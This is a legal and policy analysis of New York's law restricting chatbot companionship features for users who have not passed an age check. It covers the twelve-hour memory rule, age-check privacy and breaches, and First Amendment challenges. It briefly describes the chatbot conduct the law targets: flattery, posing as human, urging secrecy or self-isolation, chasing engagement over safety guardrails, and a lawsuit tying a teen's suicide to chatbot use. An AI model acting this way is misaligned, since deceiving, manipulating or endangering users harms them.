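Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Buffalo tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has kidney disease and asks what she should eat. A week later she opens the chatbot again and asks for a dinner plan that takes her illness into account. She hasn't gone through an age check.

She is in New York, and the chatbot can discuss any topic, so the law applies and the exemption for research or technical assistance doesn't. One restricted feature is using information about a user's health, or "matters personal to the user", that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Her diagnosis is week-old health information, so the restriction covers it. The company meets the first condition because it doesn't believe she is a minor. But it hasn't used a permitted method to establish that she is an adult, so it would break the law if its chatbot used the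 diagnosis to plan her dinner.

The memory category applies even though she asked, because unlike the category on emotional questions, it isn't limited to what the chatbot does unprompted. Brinsa points out that it also has no exception for a company with good motives. Continuing last week's conversation instead of starting a new one wouldn't help her either. The law doesn't define a "session", which matters to someone who closes the app at lunch and returns in the afternoon, but after a week the twelve-hour limit applies in any case.

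If she passes an age check, the company may turn the memory on. The law's wording, that the company "has used" a permitted method, suggests that she won't need to repeat the check for every conversation. If she prefers not to be checked, she can tell the chatbot about her illness again, which should be lawful because the chatbot would be using information she had just provided. The law restricts using old information, not storing it, so the company can keep last week's conversation in her history for her to read and copy from. She could also ask from Ontario, where the New York law wouldn't apply.

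Having to repeat herself is only a nuisance when she wants a dinner plan. It is worse when she doesn't realize that the old information is relevant. Brinsa relates an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using what the child said to give a warning. The woman in Buffalo could have a similar problem if she asked about ibuprofen for a sore back, because the drug can be dangerous for people with kidney disease. The chatbot could still give her the same warning it would give anyone, but it couldn't tell her that the warning applied to her.

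This is an odd result for a law meant to protect minors. The legislature was understandably worried about chatbots that use a teenager's confidences to seem like a close friend. But the restriction it wrote also covers a chatbot that reminds a user about an allergy, and it applies to everyone who hasn't passed an age check. The attorney general's regulations may be able to soften the restriction, but they can't easily remove a category that the statute lists.

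### When the law takes effect

The printed bill still has the law starting on 1 January 2027, but the June date in Fingerlakes1.com's account of the attorney general's release is unlikely to be one reporter's mistake. By 30 October, more than two weeks before James announced the unit, Bot Mutiny had already seen a news report that gave the date as 1 June 2027. The governor's press release said only that the law would start "in the coming months", which is a strange way to describe a settled date nine weeks away. The approval memo attached to the bill may record an agreement to delay the start.

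A later start would also make practical sense. The attorney general's office took almost two years to adopt the SAFE for Kids rules after opening its first consultation on 1 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act implementing rules enter into force*. It could hardly write and finalize separate chatbot rules in nine weeks.

The governor and the legislature most likely agreed to move the date to 1 June. But an approval memo can't change a statute, so the date remains 1 January until the legislature passes an amendment. Its regular session doesn't open until early January, so the law may formally take effect briefly before the legislature delays it. The main remaining doubt is whether the memo contains the June date. Companies probably face little risk in the meantime, because the attorney general enforces the law and her office appears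 to be working to the later date.

The chatbot law's start date also affects which age checks count. The SAFE for Kids rules take effect on 25 January 2027. If the chatbot law starts on 1 January, companies will have to rely on the fallback, including its weaker option for people without ID, for the first 24 days. If it starts in June, the SAFE for Kids rules will have been in force for four months, and adults should be able to pass without government ID from the first day.

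## What do age checks put at risk, and are there less intrusive ways?

Reclaim The Net's main privacy worry is that a company will store a user's proof of age, even if briefly, next to the record of what that user told the chatbot. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, often from accounts without their real names. Uploading a driver's license would link those conversations to a name, a face and a home address.

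An age check adds more to this risk for someone with a free account under a made-up name than for someone who pays for a subscription by credit card. The subscriber has usually given the company a name already.

### What companies must delete

Section 1804(2) of the chatbot law lets a company use the information it collects for an age check only to determine whether the user is a minor, and requires the company to delete it "immediately after an attempt" to do so. The word "attempt" means the rule also covers failed checks. If a face scan doesn't show whether someone is 17 or 20, the company can't keep the picture to improve its software.

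The chatbot law is stricter than the SAFE for Kids rules about keeping age-check data. Those rules let a platform keep the data if it removes the identifying details, according to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026), a news report from anoni.net. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is concerned that companies could train AI models on such data, or that someone could re-identify people from it after a breach. The chatbot law doesn't offer the option of keeping de-identified data, and a statute overrides a regulation, so this objection shouldn't apply to chatbots.

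A company that broke the rule would risk a fine, and the New York State Senate text also lets the attorney general ask a court to order the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data" and of any algorithm trained on it. The wording leaves some room for a company to argue that it obtained the data lawfully and merely kept it too long.

Reclaim The Net is right that a company or its contractor will usually have to hold the information at least briefly. It is less clear that the information will be stored "next to" the conversations. The chatbot law doesn't require companies to keep the two apart. But according to Inside Privacy, testers must examine data segregation, deletion and encryption, among other things, for the annual certification under the SAFE for Kids rules. A method that put passport scans in the same database as chat logs ought to fail. If the chatbot law takes effect before those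 rules do, companies could use uncertified methods in the meantime, though the duty to delete would apply from the start.

A bigger gap is that the deletion rule covers only information a company collects *for* an age check. ZwillGen explains that a company may also infer age from a user's existing activity. On a chatbot, that activity consists of conversations, and software could search a year of them for signs of age, such as a mention of a mortgage or a chemistry teacher. The company wouldn't have to delete the conversations, because it collected them to run the chatbot. Although the user wouldn't have to hand over a document, the check would draw on the most private material the company has.

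The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) recommended that social media platforms use data they already collect or process to determine whether a user is an adult. This makes sense as a way to collect less data, but it is less reassuring when the existing data includes things someone said in confidence.

### The exception for legal compliance

A company may keep age-check information where New York or federal law makes that necessary. The exception doesn't mention the laws of other states or countries, and "necessary" should rule out keeping a license scan merely because it might be useful later.

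The SAFE for Kids rules require social media platforms to keep certain records of age checks for at least five years, including the fact that a check was attempted, the method that worked, the date and the result. Inside Privacy's list also includes "information collected for compliance with these requirements", which could mean almost anything, including the ID itself. But *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* says the rules don't require platforms to keep any other personally identifying data. That reading is more plausible because the rules also require platforms to delete or de-identify the underlying data.

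It isn't clear that chatbot companies have to keep these records. The chatbot law adopts the methods that the SAFE for Kids rules permit, but does not expressly adopt their record-keeping requirements. Most companies will still want some proof that they carried out a check, since they face penalties if they didn't. The attorney general could issue regulations specifying what they may keep.

A bare record like this is much less dangerous than a copy of a license, because a thief would learn only that a certain account belongs to an adult who passed a face scan in March. EFF still counts the five-year record as a risk. That concern is reasonable if a contractor also holds a log with real names and times, because someone with both could match them. The SAFE for Kids rules hold outside verification companies to the same limits as the platforms that hire them. The chatbot law's deletion rule doesn't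 say who must comply, but it covers the information no matter who holds it, and the attorney general can sue "any person" who breaks the law.

Lawsuits are a harder case, because a company that expects to be sued generally has to preserve relevant evidence. If the dispute is about how a 15-year-old passed as an adult, that evidence includes the selfie. The duty to preserve it comes largely from court decisions and court rules, and the chatbot law doesn't say whether those count as "law or regulation". A company could therefore argue that it must keep images its users expect it to delete. The attorney general would do well to address this before the first such case, because investigators and opposing lawyers can demand only images that still exist.

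### What went wrong at Discord and IDScan

In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said that hackers may have seen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Either figure could be wrong, because hackers who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate and a company has a reason to give the lowest number it can defend. The hackers also took names, usernames and email addresses, so whoever has the files can connect faces and legal names to Discord accounts, which is close to what Reclaim The Net fears for chatbots.

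Fortune (2026) reported that Discord called the attack "not a breach of Discord" but of 5CA, a contractor it used for customer support. The distinction matters to Discord legally, but it makes little difference to someone whose passport photo is for sale.

The contractor had the photos because it was reviewing appeals about users' ages. New York's rules also create an appeals process, and give companies ten business days to respond to an appeal or ask for more information. Deletion "immediately after an attempt" presumably can't happen until someone has reviewed the evidence, so a scanned license could legally sit in a support queue for two weeks. The option to appeal without government ID should reduce that risk. Still, regulators focus mostly on the automated check, although the Discord breach happened in the manual process behind it.

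A much larger breach came to light in September 2026. IDScan, a Louisiana company, checks identity documents for businesses such as car rental firms, entertainment venues and cannabis shops. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) describes a criminal service that offered scans of more than 153 million U.S. and Canadian licenses, with Krebs's own as a free sample. His blank search returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records, which fits the seller's claims.

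IDScan gave the Illinois attorney general a far lower estimate of 13 to 15 million people affected, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). Repeat scans of the same license might explain part of the difference, but IDScan called its estimate preliminary and didn't say how it reached it.

Businesses scanned these IDs in person, and IDScan stored them so that it could recognize returning customers. The chatbot law would forbid keeping IDs for that purpose, so the breach is weak evidence about companies that delete them on time. It does show how long a failure can go unnoticed. Hackers had access for at least five months, and IDScan learned of the problem around 1 September from outside sources, including the FBI. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*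 that the notice IDScan later posted on its website was set up so that search engines would not list it.

Krebs later identified more than twenty other ID-checking firms whose standard settings often retain scans, and clients often pay more to have the scans deleted, according to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms*. The chatbot law has no exception for small companies, so a small company that buys a standard ID-checking service and doesn't change the settings could break the deletion rule without realizing it, and its users would have no way to know.

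We can't estimate from either breach how likely an age check is to end in a leak without knowing how many checks ended safely. But the theft of a license is hard to undo, because people can't change their face or date of birth the way they can change a password.

### Adults who fail the check

Inaccurate age checks reduce privacy as well as convenience, because adults who fail an easy check, most likely young adults, have to reveal more to pass the next one. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested six programs that estimate age from faces. The best was off by about three years on average on visa photos, and error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. Newer programs are probably better, but even an average error of two years is large when a check has to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

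Age checks that don't use a face have other weaknesses. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026), Andy Lulham of Verifymy, an age-checking company, explains how it estimates age from an email address. The company can check databases to see whether the person has used the address with a mortgage provider, credit card company or utility. This takes little effort from the user and doesn't require reading their email. It presumably works less well for a recent immigrant, or for a 19-year-old who lives with their parents and has never had a bill in their own name.

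The SAFE for Kids rules cap the share of minors whom an age-check method may pass as adults, but not the share of adults it may wrongly turn away. Testers must measure that second error, and the annual certification must report it for users aged 18 to 30. In *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, Winecoff (2026) argues that the lack of a cap gives companies an incentive to choose methods that wrongly refuse adults. Winecoff, who works at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center, otherwise thinks the rules are a solid foundation and recommends limiting both errors.

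The missing limit could affect many adults. Suppose a million adult users in New York ask a chatbot for the restricted features, and its age check wrongly refuses 5% of them. The check could still meet every accuracy standard in the rules, but 50,000 people would have to try another method, appeal or give up. If most of them appealed with a copy of their license, the company would have a collection of IDs not much smaller than the one Discord's contractor lost.

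The rules help adults whose results are unclear. If every method a company offers is inconclusive, and the company has no other knowledge that the user is a minor, it may presume that the user is an adult. Someone who declines to show ID after the other methods prove inconclusive can appeal instead. A 22-year-old whose age the software estimates as 16 with high confidence can also appeal, but the presumption doesn't apply to her.

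New York has no figures on evasion yet because the SAFE for Kids rules haven't taken effect. The rules require an age-check method to detect 98% of attempts to get around it in tests, but a laboratory can more easily check whether a printed photograph fools a camera than whether a teenager will borrow a sister's account. Teenagers can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else. Under the rules, social media platforms must take reasonable steps to detect this. EFF expects that platforms will track everyone's location more as a result, and that people who use a VPN for their own privacy will run into trouble. If chatbot companies adopt the same measures, which seems likely because the law protects only users physically in New York, adults will lose some location privacy even if they never ask for a restricted feature.

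### What James and her critics say about privacy

In July 2026 James said that age checks were "not a question of privacy". She was presumably talking about social media, since her office released the SAFE for Kids rules that month and Governor Hochul hadn't yet signed the chatbot law. Neither Vielkind nor Hughes (2026), in *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*, includes the remark in an account of the 28 July announcement, and it is hard to know how she meant it without the surrounding exchange. If she meant that age checks carry no privacy risk, she was wrong. Her own rules limit what companies can collect and require them to delete it, which would be unnecessary if there were no risk.

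She may instead have meant that the rules already deal with the risk, and the state has a decent case for that. Companies may collect only the minimum information they need to check age and can't use it for anything else. Government ID is usually optional, and outside testers must examine companies' security every year. People who refuse every check can keep using social media without the personalized feed. Large platforms already hold far more information about most users than an age check would add. Without age checks, companies will go on giving children features that the legislature considers unsafe. Common Sense Media, which helped develop the chatbot law, calls the rules' age assurance standards "strong and reasonable".

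Most of this applies to chatbots too, but the chatbot law doesn't require companies to keep serving adults who refuse an age check. The state's case also depends on companies and their contractors following the rules. The rules are good as written, but the breaches so far have mostly come from poor practice.

EFF rejects age verification altogether, and told the attorney general in its comments that such requirements are "incompatible with privacy and free expression rights for everyone". EPIC accepts that the state will require checks, but wants fewer people to go through them, with stronger limits on data and more choice for users. It also suggested that the attorney general approve companies' plans for age checks in advance, which might identify a careless contractor before hackers exploit its mistakes.

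Others share Reclaim The Net's concern about the data. On 23 November members of Congress from both parties wrote to several identity verification companies, asking them to collect, share and keep less data. NetChoice, a trade group that has sued over other states' social media laws, also objects to the SAFE for Kids rules on privacy grounds. But it overstates the problem when it says that "every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information". Users can decline the checks, and those who agree may only have to confirm an email address. NetChoice's members would also have to pay for the checks.

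Other respected groups share Reclaim The Net's concerns about breaches and retained data. EFF and EPIC disagree about whether these risks are a reason to reject age checks or to design them better, and the answer depends largely on how good the alternatives are.

### Ways to reveal less

The approaches differ in what a user gives up and in who receives it:

| Approach | What it reveals | Who learns it | What it fails to prevent |
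|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Name, face, date of birth and often address | The company or its contractor | Theft before deletion; exclusion of adults without ID |
| Face estimation | An image of the user's face | The company or its contractor | Mistakes about people near 18 |
| Email lookup | Where the person has used the address | The contractor | Mistakes about people with few financial records |
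| Duties based on actual knowledge | Nothing new | Nobody | Use by minors whose age the company doesn't know |
| Age signal from a device | An age range | Apps that receive the signal | False ages entered at setup |
| Cryptographic credential | That the user is over 18 | The chatbot company | Use of a borrowed phone; exclusion of adults without a credential |

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, imposes certain duties only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. The company must then disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Adults don't have to prove their age, which removes Reclaim The Net's privacy objection. But a company can avoid these duties by not asking users their age. Legislators could extend the duties to users whom the company *should* know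 to be minors, but companies would then have a reason to search conversations for clues about age.

Under another California law, AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a device's operating system will tell apps the user's age range, based on an age the account owner enters during setup. A parent setting up a child's phone can do this once for all its apps without showing anyone a document, but a 15-year-old setting up a phone alone can lie. In New York, such a signal could help a chatbot company recognize children, but it couldn't unlock the restricted features because the state's fallback rule doesn't accept a user's own word that they are an adult. EFF also opposes AB 1043, partly because of the burden on small and open-source developers.

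Since April 2026, Singapore has required five app stores, including those of Apple and Google, to establish whether a user is under 18 rather than rely on the account holder's word alone. The methods range from checking an identity document to using AI to estimate age from a face or voice. One check by an app store could replace dozens by separate companies, most of which have less experience with security. But it would also give more information to Apple and Google, which already have a great deal, and it wouldn't by itself cover someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser.

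Cryptographic credentials reveal the least of any method that actually establishes that someone is an adult. The technique is called a zero-knowledge proof, and it works roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a motor vehicle department, checks a person's identity once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone.
2. The chatbot company asks whether the user is over 18.
3. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a genuine credential with a date of birth early enough to qualify. The proof doesn't contain the date, the person's name or the credential itself.
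4. The company checks the proof against the issuer's public key and learns only that the answer is yes.

In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn which chatbot the person is using either. The chatbot company would hold no license scans for hackers to steal. The European Union's age verification scheme takes this approach, and in 2025 Google made its software for such proofs available to anyone.

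New York permits these proofs but doesn't require them. It encourages them by exempting a company that offers one from having to offer an alternative to government ID. But people will often need a government ID to get the credential, so an adult without an ID could end up worse off because the company chose the more private technology.

A zero-knowledge proof also can't show who is holding the phone, and does nothing about what the company already knows from an email address, a payment card or the conversations themselves. EFF (2026) argues in a chapter of its age verification guide that such proofs are "Not A Solution to Age-Gating Mandates". That is true if the objection is to the mandate, but a zero-knowledge proof solves most of the problem Reclaim The Net raises, which is that a chatbot company might store a license next to someone's conversations.

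New York could get much of the benefit by requiring large chatbot companies to offer both such a proof and a method for people without ID, and by having them check only users who ask for the restricted features, as EPIC proposed for social media. The legislature could also have made fewer features depend on a check. The chatbot law bars outputs that promote suicide or self-harm only until a check shows that the user is an adult, although few adults would object to losing them. Banning them for everyone would protect a 15-year-old who fools the face scan, and wouldn't require anyone's data.

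## Do the chatbot rules restrict speech?

Banning an output for everyone would spare people an age check, but the state would then decide what a chatbot may tell adults. The chatbot law already limits what chatbots may tell adults who haven't passed a check, so Reclaim The Net objects to it as a speech code as well as a privacy risk.

The objection is partly right. A court would probably let New York keep some of the restricted features, such as sexually explicit role-play, away from minors. Other restricted features, such as opinions and flattery, are ordinary conversation, and the state will have trouble defending those restrictions under the First Amendment. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on the law, and nobody appears to have challenged it.

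### The twelve restricted features

Section 1800(8) of the law, printed in full in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists the twelve features as (a) to (l). The table puts them in plainer words. The last column isn't in the statute, which treats all the features alike.

| Letter | What the chatbot may not do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Posing as a person |
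| (b) | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure | Posing as a person |
| (c) | Give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when asked | Ordinary conversation |
| (d) | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Ordinary conversation |
| (e) | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond directly answering the user | Ordinary conversation |
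| (f) | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Ordinary conversation |
| (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Posing as a person |
| (h) | Have any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | Depends on regulations |
| (i) | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Serious harm |
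| (j) | Encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, self-isolate, or avoid help from professionals or suitable adults | Serious harm |
| (k) | Pursue user engagement at the expense of its own safety guardrails | Depends on the guardrails |
| (l) | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Serious harm |

At the signing, Governor Hochul talked mainly about serious harm and chatbots posing as people. LaCasse reports that Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot, and promised that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. She also described the memory limit as a rule against keeping sensitive health information, but (f) restricts using that information.

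### Four replies tested against the text

Suppose a chatbot gives each of the following replies to someone who hasn't passed an age check.

The Business Council gives the example of a chatbot telling a student who has solved an equation, "I think you did a great job on that answer." "I think" presents the praise as the chatbot's own opinion, so (c) appears to cover it. If the work was mediocre, the reply may also be flattery under (d), though the law doesn't define flattery. "The answer is right, and each step is clear" would probably avoid both problems and tell the student the same thing, though less warmly.

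Suppose a 17-year-old asks whether the voting age should be 16, and the chatbot says that it thinks so. The law restricts that answer even though the user asked for it, because (c) covers opinions whether "prompted or unprompted". The chatbot may still set out the arguments on each side. It might also be free to state flatly that the voting age should be 16, since the law restricts outputs "framed as" personal opinions and a flat assertion isn't framed that way. The restriction would then affect how the chatbot words a political opinion, but not whether it can express one. It is hard to see how this protects a teenager, who may well find the flat assertion more persuasive.

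If a user writes that her grandmother has died, a chatbot might reply that it is so sorry and ask how she is coping. "So sorry" could suggest human emotion under (a), although most people would take it as good manners. Under (e), the chatbot may ask about her feelings only as "a direct response to a user prompt". The question seems to me about as direct as a response can be, but she didn't ask for it, and a cautious company would leave it out.

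Finally, suppose a user with COVID asks what to do, and the chatbot tells him to stay home and away from other people. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned the legislature in a letter that the restriction on encouraging people to "self-isolate" could prohibit basic public health advice (CCIA, 2026). This example is weaker than the others because the phrase appears in (j) between secrecy and avoiding help, and courts read words in context. Probably no prosecutor would bring such a case.

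Context helps less with fiction. A summary of *Romeo and Juliet* describes suicide without endorsing it. But if a teenager asks for a short story where one character talks the others into getting drunk, the story arguably contains promotion of unlawful alcohol use, and (i) has no exception for fiction.

### What the critics said, and which draft they meant

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum made the best-known criticism of the wording. LaCasse quotes her calling the categories "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". Levy summarizes her comments to the Associated Press as "broadly worded or undefined". Gluck expected the wording to cause legal confusion and complicate enforcement. She doesn't call the law unconstitutional or oppose regulating chatbots in New York in either report. She also called the law one of the two most comprehensive of its kind, along with California's.

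The Business Council went through the features one by one, but it was attacking a draft. The legislature amended the bill twice, and several of the objections no longer apply:

| Objection | Does it apply to the signed law? |
|---|---|
| A ban on "I", "my" and "me" would break normal conversation | No. Only the first draft had the ban |
| Private lawsuits with punitive damages would invite opportunistic claims | No. Only the attorney general can sue under the law |
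| Model developers with no link to the user would be liable | Mostly not. The signed law drops developers as a category, though a developer that runs its own chatbot is an operator |
| An AI tutor couldn't say "I think" | Yes |
| A mental health tool couldn't ask "How are you feeling?" | Yes, if the question is unprompted |
| The twelve-hour memory limit is arbitrary and would harm useful products | Yes |
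| The engagement rule is vague and circular | Yes |
| Educational tools have no exemption | Mostly. The new exemption for research and technical assistance covers only tools that can't discuss anything else |
| A chatbot that constantly discloses that it is AI can still break the law | Yes |

The New York State Senate's first draft would have banned chatbots from using personal pronouns, which it listed as one way of simulating companionship. A shopping assistant could not have said "I found three options." The second draft removed the ban, so objections to it concern a version that did not pass. CCIA's letter of 4 June also quotes outdated wording, on companionship and flattery, that the sponsors had already replaced.

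Some amendments broadened the law. The New York State Senate's first draft barred flattery and sycophancy only when the chatbot put them above "the user's safety". The second draft barred flattery outright and added the words "prompted or unprompted" to the restriction on opinions. Both changes are in the signed law. Critics therefore have more grounds to object now than they did in January to the limits on flattery and opinions, the two restricted features that look most like ordinary speech.

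### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment protects people, and a chatbot is not a person. If a chatbot's output isn't speech, New York can regulate it much as it regulates consumer products, and most of the constitutional argument against the rules fails.

People usually cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit Sewell Setzer's mother brought in Florida. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and other protected media, but she thought they hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression. She did let the company rely on its users' right to *receive* speech.

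Both sides tend to overstate what *Garcia* decided. Conway left the First Amendment question open, and a settlement in January 2026 ended the lawsuit before she could return to it. Her ruling also doesn't bind courts in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of 98 state bills on chatbots, lists *Garcia* among the cases whose themes, such as dependence on humanlike chatbots, reappear in legislation. That influence comes from the family's allegations rather than the First Amendment ruling.

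A challenger's stronger argument rests on users' rights, because it holds even if a chatbot's output is nobody's speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to tell the post office they wanted foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and didn't need to decide whether a foreign government had any. An adult who must pass an age check before a chatbot will give an opinion could make a similar complaint.

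The company has its own free-speech claim because it trains the model and deliberately chooses the model's tone and what it will say. A user who asks a chatbot to help write a campaign speech also has a claim. I expect courts to give chatbot output at least some protection, and legislatures should plan for that.

### Does the law regulate design or content?

The statute calls its categories "design features", and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* described the legislation as a "novel design-based bill". The distinction matters because courts are more lenient with laws about how a product works than with laws about what it expresses. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-based if it applies because of the topic discussed or the message expressed, even if the legislature uses the word "design".

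A rough way to tell the difference is to ask whether an inspector could check compliance without reading the conversation. This is close to the legal test, but not the same. An inspector can see whether a social media app sends notifications at 2 a.m. without reading them, but would have to read a chatbot's replies to find flattery. The chatbot law's memory limit falls in between, because a company can build it as a software setting, but someone still has to decide which facts are "personal to the user".

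Design rules have done fairly well in court. California restricts addictive social media feeds for minors, and TikTok, Meta and Google asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing parts of that law against them. Judge Edward Davila denied all their requests in August in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The ruling helps New York defend the SAFE for Kids Act, which regulates similar feeds. It helps the chatbot law less, because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while most of the chatbot features New York restricts concern the chatbot's own words.

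*Garcia* supports the same conclusion. Judge Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as weak age checks, rather than the ideas and expressions in it. If New York courts drew that line, the memory limit could plausibly count as a rule about design, and the engagement rule might too, but the restriction on personal opinions could not.

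Even the ban on promoting suicide regulates content. It also favors one viewpoint, since a chatbot may argue against suicide but not for it, and courts are especially suspicious of such laws. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. New York's wording covers both encouragement ("endorsement or promotion") and assistance ("facilitate"). The Minnesota law applied to everyone, and New York has a much stronger case for protecting children. But its restriction also applies to adults who haven't passed an age check, so the precedent is still relevant.

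### How strictly would a court review it?

Courts use different tests depending on what a law does to speech:

- Strict scrutiny usually applies to content-based laws. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive approach would work. Most laws fail.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law burdens speech only incidentally. The law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to.
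- A more relaxed test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it offers.

New York would most like to rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites check users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state's power to keep such material from children includes requiring proof of age, and that the law burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material.

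The decision helps New York a lot with sexually explicit content, (l), but it doesn't fit perfectly because the Texas law covers only material without serious value for minors. New York borrows its definition from the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which Congress wrote with pictures in mind. How that definition applies to written descriptions is unclear, and New York makes no exception for a passage from a serious novel.

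*Paxton* supports the rest of the list much less, because minors have a right to hear opinions. The Texas law could pass intermediate scrutiny because it restricted obscene material, which minors have no right to see. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. The Court also required direct evidence that the games caused harm, not just studies that found a correlation. New York has no such evidence about flattery, as the dispute over harm to teenagers shows.

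Under strict scrutiny, New York would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as its 2025 law on AI companions, wouldn't be enough. Both the Business Council and CCIA asked the legislature to let that law work first. Their members would save money if it did, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A court might also ask why a parent can't give permission, since the Supreme Court in *Brown* doubted that the state should override parents who didn't object.

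Recent rulings elsewhere give each side something:

| State law | Result in 2026 | Relevance to New York |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's limits on minors' use of social media | Blocked in February | A limit on access to lawful speech can fail even when it protects children |
| California's restrictions on addictive feeds | Still enforceable after the August order | Courts may accept rules about how a service works |
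| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" | Still enforceable after a second ruling in September | Courts may accept limits on a specific, harmful AI output |

The Virginia law limited users under 16 to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent agreed to change the limit. NetChoice persuaded a federal judge to block it on First Amendment grounds (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, 2026). The Minnesota law, which bans tools that make fake nude images of real people, is closer to New York's chatbot rules because it limits what an AI system may produce. According to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the judge wrote that xAI, the company challenging the law, did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. Whether New York has a compelling interest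 in curbing chatbots' compliments is more likely to be disputed.

The judge also held xAI's timing against it. The company sued almost three months after the governor signed the law and just days before it took effect, which suggested that it didn't fear irreparable harm. A similarly late challenge to New York's chatbot law would probably face the same objection.

### New York's earlier speech laws

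James has defended two other online speech laws in court. Both laws are about disclosure, so the cases aren't direct precedents, but one shows how New York's judges might uphold a badly worded statute.

After a gunman murdered Black shoppers in Buffalo in 2022, the legislature passed the Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social networks to give users a way to report hateful conduct and to publish a policy on how they respond. Eugene Volokh, a law professor and blogger, sued with others, and a federal judge blocked the law. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, said in *Volokh v. James* that the outcome depended on how the statute was read. The law was unconstitutional if it forced networks to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. If a general complaints button and a neutral policy were enough to comply, the relaxed *Zauderer* test applied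 and the law survived. The court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, to decide which reading was correct.

On 23 June 2026 the Court of Appeals chose the milder reading by four votes to three. Mann and Polster (2026) explain in *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* that this reading requires little of networks. A network can comply by providing a button for complaints of any kind and publishing a policy of never removing anything. When they wrote in July, the case was back at the Second Circuit, which had asked for more briefing. They expected that court to lift the block on the law.

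The other case, *X Corp. v. James*, concerns the Stop Hiding Hate Act. The company behind the social network X sued in June 2025 over the act's requirement that large platforms report to the attorney general on flagged posts and what they did about them. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Mann and Polster. X had already challenged a similar California law. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the West Coast found that parts of that law probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce them. A win for X in New York would make mandatory reporting about speech harder to defend, but it would have little bearing on a ban on flattery, which requires no reporting.

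NetChoice has opened two more cases. On 13 November 2026 it sued over a law that will require warning labels on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the law an attempt to make websites the state's "mouthpieces". By 28 November NetChoice had also asked a federal judge to block the SAFE for Kids rules on personalized feeds and overnight alerts before they take effect on 25 January. The state replies that those rules give parents a say in whether children get these features (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). The chatbot law has no parental override, so the state can't make that argument for it.

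### Is the wording too vague?

Due process requires a law to be clear about what it prohibits and to limit the discretion of whoever enforces it. Courts apply this more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who can't tell what is prohibited will avoid lawful speech too. A chatbot company has a strong reason to do so, since its chatbot has millions of conversations and each violation could bring a penalty.

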